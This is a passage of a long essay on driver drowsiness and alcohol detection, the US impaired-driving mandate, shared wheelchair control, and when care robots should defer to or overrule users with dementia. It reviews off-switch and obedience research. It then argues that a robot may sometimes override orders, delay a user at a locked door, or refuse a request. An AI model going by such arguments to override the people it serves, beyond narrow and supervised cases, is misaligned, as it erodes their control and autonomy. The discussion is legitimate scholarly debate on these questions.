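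Her assistance is already on, so the car steers throughout. Without it, a car drifting sideways at half a metre per second would leave a normal lane in less than two seconds, before she counted as asleep under any of these rules. Lane support therefore has to react to the drift itself, and Euro NCAP allows it to become more sensitive when the driver looks away even briefly.

A car can earn the same two points whether it stops on the hard shoulder, in an emergency area, in a slower lane or in its original lane, or is still moving at under 10 km/h. The deaths in San Antonio and Philadelphia suggest that a car that reaches the shoulder should earn more points than one that stops in a live lane.

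### Testing with drivers who are wide awake

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) explains how laboratories check manufacturers' claims. A test driver puts on one randomly chosen item (a cap, a brimless hat, a face mask or very dark sunglasses), then looks away or shuts their eyes on cue. To check the sleep warning, they close their eyes for up to 7 seconds. To check the controlled stop, they keep their eyes closed for at least 13 seconds, or stare at their lap for at least 14, and continue until the car has completed the stop.

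These tests show whether a car times closed eyelids correctly, but not whether it recognises tiredness while the eyes are still open, when a warning would do more good. For drowsiness and alcohol, Euro NCAP relies mainly on a dossier from the manufacturer and reserves the right to investigate. The dossier has to cover drivers of different ages, sexes and skin tones, because a camera may work less well for some groups.

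Testers also drive each car on public roads and note every false warning. If drivers are likely to find a feature intolerable, Euro NCAP may withhold the points for that feature.

Some gaps remain. The monitoring is allowed to stop working completely when the driver wears very dark sunglasses, as long as the car notifies the driver within ten seconds. Euro NCAP now includes phones held up against the view through the windscreen, a kind of position that could fool the camera in the Philadelphia Ford, but only when they are held to the left or right of the central area.

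### The rules for warnings and stops in Europe

European law sets a lower standard than Euro NCAP, but every manufacturer has to meet it. All new cars in the European Union have had to include a drowsiness warning system since July 2024. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2021/1341, the system works above 70 km/h and has to warn drivers by level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. It can pass its approval test with an average sensitivity just over 40 percent, so it may miss more than half of drowsy drivers.

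The EU has required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026. Commission Delegated Regulation 2023/2590 requires the warning after the driver looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at lower speeds. The EU also requires manufacturers to prepare cars for an alcohol interlock, a breathalyser test the driver must pass before the engine starts, but it does not require anyone to fit one.

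UN regulations, which European countries and Japan apply but the United States does not, cover automatic stops. Regulation 79, on steering, permits a car to steer itself to a safe stop when its driver is unresponsive. Regulation 171 covers assistance that the driver must supervise, like the woman's. It requires escalating warnings and then an automatic stop if the driver does not respond.

Regulation 157 applies to cars that drive themselves on motorways while the person at the wheel does something else. The car has to keep checking that this person could take over, using at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate movement, from the past 30 seconds. When the person needs to take over, the car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop on its own. It should then brake at no more than 4 m/s² with its hazard lights on. Ten seconds is a reasonable time to give someone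 who is answering an email, but the car shouldn't have to wait if it already has good evidence that the person has collapsed, for example from a stroke.

### The American mandate

US law demands more than European law but has achieved less in practice. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, ordered a safety standard requiring technology to prevent impaired driving in all new passenger cars. As NHTSA quotes the law, the technology can monitor how a person drives, measure whether their blood alcohol is over the limit, or do both. It must work passively, without any action by the driver, and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" if it detects impairment.

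The final rule was due by November 2024. The law allows up to three more years if the standard can't yet meet the general requirements for vehicle safety rules, and NHTSA must explain the delay to Congress every year. In January 2024, the agency asked for public comments and received more than 3,000 distinct ones. It had not formally proposed a rule by 24 October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026).

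Accuracy is a large part of the reason, since even very rare errors would strand many sober drivers. Since 2008, NHTSA and an industry body have worked on the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, a program that is developing breath and touch sensors. Several states have put breath sensors in government cars to gather data, but these sensors aren't passive because the driver has to breathe towards them.

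A less obvious difficulty is testing, because a federal safety standard needs an objective test so manufacturers can be certain in advance whether a car will pass. For breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. Testing a camera system would require imitating a drunk person's eyes, face and driving, repeatably and at several levels of drunkenness, and there is no accepted way to do that. A regulator that has to defend its standard in court can't avoid the problem by reading a dossier, as Euro NCAP can.

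How the car should respond depends heavily on when it detects the alcohol. If it is parked and won't start, the driver stays where they had already chosen to be and has time to take a second test or call a taxi. Once the car is moving, alcohol makes it harder for the driver to manoeuvre safely, and stopping in a live lane endangers everyone behind.

Breath or touch sensors are better than cameras for deciding whether a car may start, because a camera that judges impairment from driving can't do so until the car is moving. Euro NCAP allows the system up to 10 minutes at 50 km/h or more to learn how the driver behaves. The car could cover more than 8 kilometres in that time, which is far enough for many drunk drivers to get home. A sensible design would use a breath sensor to decide whether the car may start, and a camera only for milder responses afterwards.

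Ignition interlocks already stop drivers with drunk-driving convictions from starting their cars after drinking. MADD reports 5.7 million blocked attempts in *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026). That is roughly one blocked attempt for every 450 drunk trips, and some of the blocked drivers probably tried again later or borrowed another car. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder et al., 2011) reviewed the studies and found that re-arrests typically fell by about two thirds while the device was in the car, but the benefit disappeared after its removal. The devices seem to restrain drivers without changing what they want to do, which is an argument for building them in permanently.

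### The argument about a "kill switch"

MADD argues that the technology is ready and cheap. It estimates that the breath sensor will cost $150 to $200 per car at first, and that the software for a car that already has a driver camera could cost as little as a few dollars. Manufacturers received the design for the breath sensor in 2025, and the supplier Smart Eye expects its alcohol-detecting camera system to appear in two Japanese models in 2028.

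The cost argument is convincing. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so at $200 each the sensors would cost about $3.2 billion. If they eventually saved 10,000 lives a year, as MADD says they would, that would be $320,000 per life, well below the $14.1 million that NHTSA uses as the cost of a death. They would be good value even if they saved only a tenth as many. The claim that the sensors are ready is much weaker. A supplier's announcement shows that the company expects to sell a product, but it doesn't show how often the product mistakes tired drivers for drunk ones.

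Opponents call the technology a kill switch. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) claims that the law lets the government disable cars remotely. The requirements that NHTSA quotes don't include remote control, and a car could meet them without connecting to a network. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* reject the related rumour that such switches will arrive next year. The law gives manufacturers at least two years after a final rule to comply, so even a rule issued this month could not bind them before December 2028.

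The privacy objection is stronger. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars* (2023) calls the measure "likely unconstitutional" and an invasion of privacy. MADD replies that the law does not authorise anyone to collect or share drivers' data. But a manufacturer might not need authorisation, and an insurer would pay well for a record of every time a car detected signs that its driver had been drinking. A rule could settle this by requiring the car to delete each reading after use. Hackers are another worry because they might be able to use the software to stop a huge number of cars. NHTSA lists both cybersecurity and privacy among the problems it has to solve first.

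The House of Representatives rejected an amendment to cut off funding for the mandate in November 2023, by 229 to 201, and a similar one on 22 January 2026, by 268 to 164. The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) records the second vote. The number of Republicans voting to keep the funding rose from 19 to 57, according to Hageman's account of the first vote and Ratchet and Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*.

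Opponents have since tried to repeal the section outright. Roy (2026) proposed this in April in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Representative Scott Perry was promoting a separate repeal bill in July, as McGreevy reported in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* (2026). But the contents list of a broad vehicle-safety bill, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), shows no repeal, and one of its sections would make NHTSA publish why overdue rules are delayed. The bill was among those in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026) in May.

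Progress may also be slow on automatic emergency braking, which helps no matter what is wrong with the driver. In late November, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its stricter braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031, as Perez reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). The agency's head said the technology had not progressed as much as expected, but safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary.

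Safety ratings could take effect sooner than either rule. IIHS plans to make features against impaired driving part of the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering adding information about them to its own ratings. A system can be useful enough to earn credit in a rating without being right nearly all the time, as it would have to be if the law required it to block drivers.

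### Sharing control

A machine doesn't have to choose between leaving someone in charge and taking over. With shared control, it can combine the person's command with its own:

u = (1 − α) × person + α × machine

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 to 1. If a wheelchair user uses the joystick to command 0.8 metres per second, the machine commands a stop, and α is 0.75, the chair moves at 0.2 metres per second.

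Choosing α is the difficult part. *A policy-blending formalism for shared control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) makes α depend on how confident the robot is about the person's goal. Suppose a chair is heading for one of two doorways, and α is twice the amount by which the probability of the more likely doorway exceeds 50 percent. At 50 percent, α is 0 and the user steers alone. At 90 percent, α is 0.8 and the chair does most of the steering.

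This rule works worst for the people who most need help. Suppose a user with a steady hand pushes towards the right door 95 percent of the time. If the chair's model is accurate and each push is independent, the chair reaches 95 percent confidence after one correct push. A user with a severe tremor, who pushes the right way only 60 percent of the time, has to make six more correct pushes than wrong ones before the chair passes 90 percent, which takes about 30 pushes on average. Someone with dementia may also change their mind halfway across the room, and a chair that has already reached high confidence in the first door will then carry them towards it.

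If α depends on danger, the chair doesn't have to guess the user's goal. For example, α could be 0 when a collision is more than 3 seconds away, rise steadily as the time shrinks, and be 1 when the collision is less than 1 second away. The user can then go anywhere that doesn't lead to a collision. But people often need to get very close to things. A resident has to bring the chair up to the table to eat, and this rule treats the table as an obstacle, so the chair needs a slow docking mode.

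Averaging two commands can also produce something worse than either. Suppose a pillar is ahead, the user steers 20 degrees left to avoid it, and the machine steers 20 degrees right. With α at 0.5, the chair drives straight into the pillar. Trautman makes this objection formally in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015). A good fix is for the machine to choose the safe command closest to the user's, which here means going left. If the user's command is already safe, the machine leaves it unchanged.

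People don't always like the help, even when it works. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) tested a robot arm that began helping before it was sure of the person's goal. Users finished faster and with less effort than with a method that waited to predict one goal. But they were divided on which they preferred, because some felt they had lost control.

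### Powered wheelchairs for people with dementia

Control matters more than speed to a wheelchair user, but many care homes don't let residents with dementia use a powered chair for fear that they will hit someone. Residents too weak to push a manual chair then have to wait for staff to move them. So a collision-avoiding chair should often be compared with having no powered chair, rather than with a perfect driver.

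*Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) describes a camera-based system that stopped a powered wheelchair before a collision and played spoken prompts about which way to turn. The system responded correctly in all the set tests with walls, walking aids and people. Older adults with cognitive impairment then drove an obstacle course with and without it, though only two completed the trial. The system limited collisions and participants found driving less demanding, but they did not finish any faster.

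In *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2011), Viswanathan, Little and colleagues tested a similar chair with six participants. Every participant had fewer collisions with the system on, and its directions helped people with poor memory or eyesight.

Eight people are far too few to reveal rare accidents, such as a chair tipping over a kerb or failing to detect a glass door. The trials do show that some people can drive a chair with help even though a care home would probably refuse them one. The potential demand is also large. Clinicians surveyed in *Adequacy of power wheelchair control interfaces for persons with severe disabilities* (Fehr, Langbein and Skaar, 2000) thought that automatic navigation would help nearly half of the patients who couldn't control a powered chair by conventional means.

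A lower speed limit would make a trial period much safer. A chair and user weighing 200 kilograms have 400 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second, but only 16 joules at 0.4. A slow chair can still trap somebody's leg against a wall, so it should cut its motors when it touches anything. With those two precautions, a home could let a resident try the chair in a supervised corridor and judge them by their driving. That seems much fairer than refusing them because of a diagnosis.

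### When control changes hands

When a wheelchair suddenly stops for an obstacle, a user who doesn't know why may try to override it by pushing the joystick harder. If the obstacle then moves away, the chair lurches forward at full speed. The chair should explain the stop aloud and wait for the joystick to return to the centre before it moves again.

UN Regulation 79 caps the force a driver needs to override a car's automatic steering at 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. This lets a driver swerve around something the car hasn't detected, but it also lets a drunk driver overpower the lane keeping with one hand. Since the car will often be wrong about who is drunk, the low limit is probably right, and the brakes have to provide the remaining protection.

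Handing control back can be more dangerous than taking it. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume driving under no time pressure. The drivers were sober and awake, yet they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Somebody who has just woken up can stay groggy for many minutes.

Under Euro NCAP's rules, the controlled stop ends when the driver responds. If a driver on the motorway wakes with a jolt and grabs the wheel, the car may treat this as a response and give her back control at 50 mph. A better design would require several seconds of steady gaze and sensible steering before returning control, keep the assistance at its most sensitive setting for the rest of the journey, and direct her to the next exit. She can still overpower the steering in the meantime if she has a good reason to swerve.

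Good assistance can also cause the inattention it is meant to protect against. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to drivers for a month. After a month with a car that kept itself in its lane, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the beginning. The sample was small, but the two Ford crashes fit the same pattern: assistance was on and nobody was watching the road.

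Some manufacturers lock drivers out of driver assistance after repeated warnings. This is a fair penalty for someone who keeps texting, because they can put the phone away, but it is a bad response to drowsiness, because it removes automatic steering from a driver who may fall asleep in the next minute. When a driver is asleep, Euro NCAP allows the car to turn on its automatic steering and spacing. A car should therefore lock out a distracted driver only after checking that they are awake, and should never switch off emergency braking.

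## Following or refusing instructions from someone whose judgement is in doubt

When a man with dementia tells his robot to unlock the front door at two in the morning, the robot has to decide how much weight to give a clear order that may be a mistake. A car that steers a sleeping driver to the hard shoulder doesn't face this problem, because she isn't giving it any orders to disobey.

### When a machine gains by deferring

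*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of this decision. A robot is trying to do what is best for a person but is unsure whether an action would help or harm them. It can act immediately, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person stop it.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to keep the door locked. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the man is confused and would get lost, in which case the lock is worth 10 to him. Otherwise he just wants some air, and the lock is worth −6 to him. Keeping it locked without asking him is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 on average. If he always chose correctly, letting him decide would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because he would accept the lock only when it helped him.

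If he chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, letting him decide is worth

6 × (1 − e) − 2.4 × e

This is more than 3.6 as long as e is below about 29 percent. If the robot were 90 percent sure that he was confused, the limit would fall to about 6 percent. So the robot has less reason to defer when the person makes more mistakes or when it is more certain of its own view.

For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

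gain from deferring = variance of the estimate × responsiveness − size of the average estimate × chance that the person overrules it

Responsiveness is how much more likely a person becomes to allow an action as the action gets better for them. Someone who chooses at random has zero responsiveness, so deferring to them can only do harm. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. The researchers add that this reasoning clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

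The man at the door would order the robot to unlock it whether he was confused or just wanted some air, so his order may also provide no evidence about which is true.

But in the game, his decision counts only as evidence about what is good for him. Most people would also mind being locked in by a robot, even if it was right. If the designer subtracts 2 from the value of acting without asking to reflect this, that value falls from 3.6 to 1.6, and the robot should defer even if he is wrong up to 52 percent of the time. How much to subtract is an ethical judgement that the designer has to make.

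*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the analysis to cases where the human and the machine have different information. Here, a rational machine always defers to a better-informed human and never to a worse-informed one. In the case of the man at the door, perhaps neither he nor the robot is better informed overall. The robot has the time and the temperature, while the man may know that his daughter has just parked outside. It seems sensible for the robot to tell him the time before he decides, though the paper shows that simple attempts to make a machine defer more can backfire.

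### When a machine should guess what someone wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives many orders from the same person. The robot assumes that an action's value is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that represent the person's preferences. It estimates the weights from past orders, then takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the person ordered something else.

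Suppose a woman always wants tea in the morning, but one morning in ten she asks for coffee by mistake. If the right drink is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, an obedient robot averages 0.9, while one that has learned her preference and always brings tea averages 1. Milli and colleagues prove that an ideal robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it should obey every order only if the person always gives the best order.

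Now suppose she orders coffee after a bad night and really wants it. The robot's model has no feature for how she slept, so the robot treats those orders as mistakes and brings tea. This robot averages 0.9, while the obedient robot averages 1. The record of orders is identical in both cases, so the robot can't use it to tell whether she is making mistakes or its model is missing something.

In the paper's simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too rarely and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they needed to but still outperformed the obedient robot. A designer should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

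The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeyed the first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain each one individually. If the model often couldn't, it was probably missing a feature, so the robot kept obeying. This improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them otherwise.

The more mistakes a person makes, the more a robot can eventually help by inferring what they want instead of just obeying. But their orders are also less reliable evidence of what they want, so the robot takes longer to learn it. A new robot should therefore be slow to overrule a confused owner, even if it may be able to help a great deal once it knows them.

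These robots treat mistakes as random, which creates a serious difficulty. If the man with dementia asks every night to go to the office, the robot will conclude that he values the office very highly, and it will become more confident each night. To correct the error, it needs other evidence, such as what he said before he was ill or how he reacts when he gets outside.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This is good advice for low-stakes choices, such as tea or coffee, but it is harder to follow when obeying could leave somebody lost in freezing weather.

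### Which refusals a person may overrule

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying refusals by their grounds. The machine checks whether a request is feasible, safe, acceptable under legal and ethical norms, and efficient. If it refuses, it must give its reasons, and the grounds determine whether the user can insist. Most of the examples in the table come from this paper.

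| Grounds for refusal | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Making a sandwich when there is no food | No |
| Dangerous to the user | Taking a wheelchair down a steep ramp | Yes |
| Dangerous to others | Running an industrial robot too close to workers | No |
| Dangerous to the machine | Driving a robotaxi off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Making an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
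| Inefficient | Cleaning a spill that another robot is due to clean | In an emergency |

The user can overrule a refusal only if they are authorised and accept liability for the result. Danger to others is different because bystanders haven't agreed to the risk, and the user can't agree on their behalf.

Slavkovik and colleagues are inconsistent about danger to the user. Elsewhere, they argue that nobody should be able to insist on an instruction that would cause direct, serious harm to anyone, including themselves. Their example is a blind person who tells a robot guide dog to cross while a driver is running a red light. The two positions are consistent if users can insist only when they know about the danger, since the blind person would hardly insist on crossing after hearing about the car.

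Suppose a wheelchair user orders the chair down a steep ramp into the garden, and the chair warns of an estimated 2 percent chance of tipping over. A sober user who enjoys risks replies that she has used the ramp for years and accepts responsibility. Warning the user and letting her accept responsibility works well in this case, and the chair should take her down.

A drunk user might give the same answer. The scheme would let him go too, because it checks his authority and his acceptance of liability but not his sobriety. Since the ramp can wait, a better response is to offer him a flatter route now and the ramp tomorrow.

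A confused user may believe that the ramp leads to his childhood home, so when he says he accepts the risk, he is thinking of a different journey. The chair should ask him to explain in his own words where the ramp goes and what could go wrong. A manufacturer shouldn't escape liability just because a user agreed without knowing where he was going. If a child is playing at the bottom of the ramp, the chair should refuse all three users.

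Danger to the user is hard to separate from danger to others, because almost every risk affects somebody else slightly. If the man with dementia gets lost, for example, a neighbour may have to search for him in the dark. If any risk to others made a refusal final, users could hardly ever overrule one. A workable rule would make a refusal final only when the risk to others is well above what people normally accept from each other.

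### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Others can advise or plead with him, but they can't compel him for his own good. As an exception, Mill allowed anyone to pull back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the bridge is risky and still wants to cross, he should be free to do so, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

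In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg built on this to distinguish two kinds of paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interference when somebody's dangerous choice isn't informed or voluntary, and temporary interference to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows interference even when the choice is fully informed and voluntary. Feinberg accepted the soft version and thought more serious and less reversible harms require better evidence that the choice is voluntary.

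Soft paternalism explains why a chair should question the confused user but take the sober risk-taker down the ramp. The drunk user is harder to classify, because he may have freely chosen to get drunk but not everything he does while drunk. Soft paternalism still supports a delay, since by morning he can make a choice that is clearly his own.

When a competent person understands a risk that falls on them, a machine should stop them only if the law requires it. There is also a respectable case for hard paternalism. Seat belt laws have saved many lives with very little inconvenience, including the lives of people who understood the danger and couldn't be bothered to buckle up. But voters can remove the legislators who pass such laws, and a wheelchair user has no similar power over the company that programmed the chair.

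### Whether a machine can judge capacity

English law has a test for whether a choice is somebody's own. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people lack the capacity to make a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate their choice. The impairment can be temporary, such as drunkenness.

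The law presumes that adults have the capacity to make their own decisions, and others must give them practical help to decide before concluding that they can't. An unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity. The test for capacity also applies to one decision at one time, so a man who can't manage his bank account may still be able to decide to sit in his garden.

Even a delusion doesn't prove that someone is unable to make a decision. In 1993, a patient with schizophrenia in an English secure hospital refused the amputation of his gangrenous leg, although surgeons gave him about a 15 percent chance of surviving without it. He falsely believed he had had a distinguished medical career. The court found that he understood his situation well enough to refuse and barred the hospital from amputating without his consent.

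Doctors often find capacity hard to judge. Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011), in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, reviewed studies that compared doctors' impressions with formal assessments. Doctors recognised only 42 percent of the patients who lacked capacity, though they were right about 96 percent of those who had it. About 54 percent of patients with Alzheimer's disease lacked capacity for the medical decisions studied. If the doctors' error rates were the same for these patients, about four in ten of those they considered capable would lack capacity. Because nearly half of the patients with Alzheimer's had capacity, a robot can't rely on the diagnosis to tell whether someone can make a decision.

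A home robot that runs on a language model can have much of the necessary conversation. It can tell the man that it is two in the morning and below freezing, ask where he is going, and check a minute later whether he remembers the temperature. Judging whether he is weighing the information is much harder, because that depends on what he cares about. A man who remembers that it is freezing but wants to see the stars may be weighing it well.

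The robot can also misjudge the man from the conversation. He may seem confused because he is hard of hearing, half asleep or annoyed that a robot is questioning him. Nearly anybody would say yes to a leading question such as "You're just going out for some air, aren't you?" A man who is confused but has good manners may also hide his confusion for several minutes.

A robot can therefore collect enough evidence to justify a short delay or a phone call. Only a human should make a finding of incapacity that takes away a choice for longer, and whoever makes it should hear the man's own words as well as the robot's conclusion.

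### Care, risk and disability

People who favour protection can argue that doing nothing isn't neutral once a robot has taken on somebody's care. The man's daughter may have gone home because the robot was there. If a night carer let him walk into the snow in his slippers, most people would call it neglect, and it would be odd to expect less of a machine sold for the same job. Protection can also preserve his freedom, because a broken hip could end his walks for good.

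But good care involves more than keeping somebody alive. In a 2007 case, the English judge James Munby asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" London and Heidari (2023) argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* that real assistance has to help people pursue the plans and projects that matter to them, and that a system that fixes a deficit without doing so may be practising unjustified paternalism.

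The argument for letting people whose judgement is in doubt take risks is that other adults are allowed to. Sober adults climb mountains and eat badly, and nobody locks them in to prevent it. In 1972 Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, called this freedom the dignity of risk. Overprotection also does physical harm, since somebody never allowed to walk alone will lose strength and confidence.

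This argument is convincing for the sober wheelchair user. It is weaker for a man who thinks it is a summer morning in 1985, because he isn't choosing to risk the cold. His wish to be outside is still real and should count, but it doesn't settle the question.

*The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) criticises designers for assuming that disabled people need help just because they are disabled. It describes María, who lives alone and has trouble with her memory, vision and balance after a stroke. She refuses a nurse and doesn't want a robot either. Her son Matthew offers her one that would send him alerts about her health. If he imposes it on her, its presence is paternalistic, and so is every alert it sends without her consent.

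The term "robot-mediated" paternalism reflects the view that a robot has no intentions of its own, and that designers, clinicians and relatives decide how it behaves. It directs attention to who chose the settings. If Matthew bought the robot and set up the alerts, it may work exactly as he wants and still fail María, who has to live with it.

Matthew may have better reasons than prejudice, because María has memory problems and is at risk of another stroke. Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care can sometimes mean overriding a person's decision, for example for safety in dementia care. But Matthew would still need specific evidence that María can't understand or weigh the danger, because refusing a nurse is at most unwise, and many people without disabilities would refuse one too.

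Their definition of robot-mediated paternalism covers any attempt to benefit a user who doesn't know about the aim or doesn't want it, so a robot that suggests an unwanted salad is in the same category as one that locks a door. A designer still has to judge how serious each intrusion is.

The criticism also applies to small acts of help that don't seem coercive. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, warn that robots may put a user's inferred needs above their stated preferences, including in dementia care. Over time, the user may lose skills and stop expecting to make their own decisions. The robot's performance figures can hide this, because finishing tasks quickly with little effort from the user looks like success. A designer should therefore measure what people can still do for themselves after six months, and how often the robot overruled them.

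### The man at the door

The robot should start by asking the man where he is going, because his reasons can be evidence of whether he is confused, while his order is not. Suppose the robot initially puts the probability that he is confused at 60 percent, and that a clear-headed man would give a workable plan 90 percent of the time and a confused man 20 percent of the time. If he says he wants ten minutes on the bench outside, the probability that he is confused falls to 25 percent. If he says he is late for a job he left twenty years ago, it rises to 92 percent.

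With the values from the off-switch example, keeping the door locked is better when the probability is above 37.5 percent. The robot should therefore unlock the door after the first answer, perhaps reminding him about his coat, and keep it locked for now after the second. If he has never shown signs of confusion, the robot shouldn't question him.

Next, the robot can delay. Feinberg's version of soft paternalism allows this for as long as it takes to find out whether the choice is voluntary, which might be a few minutes. The delay needs a time limit, because without one it amounts to a refusal. The robot should tell him that it is holding the door while it checks.

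During the delay, the robot can offer an alternative, such as a cup of tea, a walk in an enclosed garden or somebody to go with him. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer a way to compare these options without knowing what he really wants. Their robot tries to preserve people's power to achieve many possible goals. Leaving out the effects of delay, one person's power is

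power = log₂(sum over all goals of (probability of achieving the goal)²)

Suppose he might want to do two things indoors and two outdoors. With the door locked, he can achieve only the indoor goals, so his power is log₂(2) = 1. With the door open, it is log₂(4) = 2 if he can find his way, but only log₂(2.5), or about 1.3, if he would achieve each outdoor goal half the time. If somebody goes with him so that he can reliably achieve the outdoor goals, his power returns to 2, so having a companion is better for him than being locked in or going out alone.

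By the same calculation, opening the door adds 1 to the power of a man who can find his way but only about 0.3 to that of a confused man. Other things equal, the robot therefore has less reason to free people who use their freedom less reliably, and disability campaigners would rightly object to that. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power, but in this example that wouldn't be enough to give the robot more reason to free the confused man.

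If he still wants to leave, the robot should contact a person he chose while he was well. He might have picked an old friend instead of his daughter, and said what the robot may tell that friend. In England, he could also have given someone a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which lets that person make decisions for him only when he lacks the capacity to make them.

A robot is justified in refusing to let a man out only as a last resort, when going out that night would be seriously dangerous, he can't explain what he is doing, and nobody can come to help. The robot should reconsider every few minutes, and the door must open if there is a fire. If he becomes so distressed that he is hurting himself against the door, keeping it locked may do more harm than a supervised walk would.

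It also matters who controls the lock. A robot that won't open the door has only declined to help if the man has a key, but it has confined him if it controls the only way out. In England, routinely keeping him in could deprive him of his liberty, which requires legal authorisation. A manual latch avoids much of this problem, but it won't protect him if he remembers it is there.

### Instructions given in advance

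The man could have settled some of these questions years ago. For example, he might have left the instruction, "If I try to go out at night and can't say where I'm going, hold the door for ten minutes and call Anna." Philosophers call an agreement to be restrained later a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

Instructions given in advance work well for people who drink. While sober, a woman can tell her car not to start on Friday nights unless she passes a breath test. She may be furious with it at midnight, but on Saturday she can judge whether the rule was a good idea and change it if it wasn't.

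Someone with dementia may never get that chance. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that an earlier, competent decision should generally govern, because it expresses the person's view of their life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that the person who exists now may have quite different interests. Suppose the man once ordered the robot never to let him wander, but now enjoys walking round the garden every night. Enforcing the old order would make him miserable because of a fear he no longer has.

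Dresser has the better argument when the man's present wish is harmless. Dworkin's view is stronger when the man is frightened, confused and heading for a main road, which is the situation he was trying to prevent with his advance instruction. Such an instruction should therefore make it easier for the robot to interfere with dangerous behaviour, but shouldn't oblige it to stop behaviour that is safe and makes him happy.

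Under English law, a valid advance decision can bind doctors, but only to withhold treatment that the person has refused. Other written wishes don't bind anyone, though whoever decides in the person's best interests must consider them. A robot's maker could make such wishes more reliable by letting the person rehearse the restraint while well, since someone who has been held at their own front door for ten minutes may decide to allow only five.

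The person must be able to cancel the instruction while they have capacity, so the robot again needs to know whether they have it. If the robot is unsure, it is safer to accept the cancellation and tell the chosen contact than to enforce the instruction against someone who may have had good reasons to change their mind.

### White lies

The robot could keep the man indoors more easily by telling him that it is Sunday and the office is closed. He might go back to bed happily, without an argument or a locked door.

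Human carers often lie to people with dementia. In *Lying to People with Dementia* (2006), James, Wood-Mitchell and colleagues surveyed 112 care staff, and nearly all said they told lies. The motive is often kind. If a widow with dementia asks every evening where her husband is, the truth may make her grieve as though hearing it for the first time.

Not all people with dementia object to being lied to. Day, James and colleagues (2011) interviewed a small group for *Do People with Dementia Find Lies and Deception in Dementia Care Acceptable?* Participants tended to accept lies told in the best interests of the person with dementia, but worried about what would happen if that person realised. The participants were able to discuss the question, so their views may not represent those of people with more advanced dementia.

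A robot has less excuse for lying than a tired carer, because it can answer the same question forty times without losing patience. A policy of lying would also apply in every home where the company has a robot, and the same software might tell a man that the lock is broken just because his family finds his walks inconvenient. Lying isn't transparent, so it fails the standard set by Andriella and colleagues, who consider influence acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for an informed refusal.

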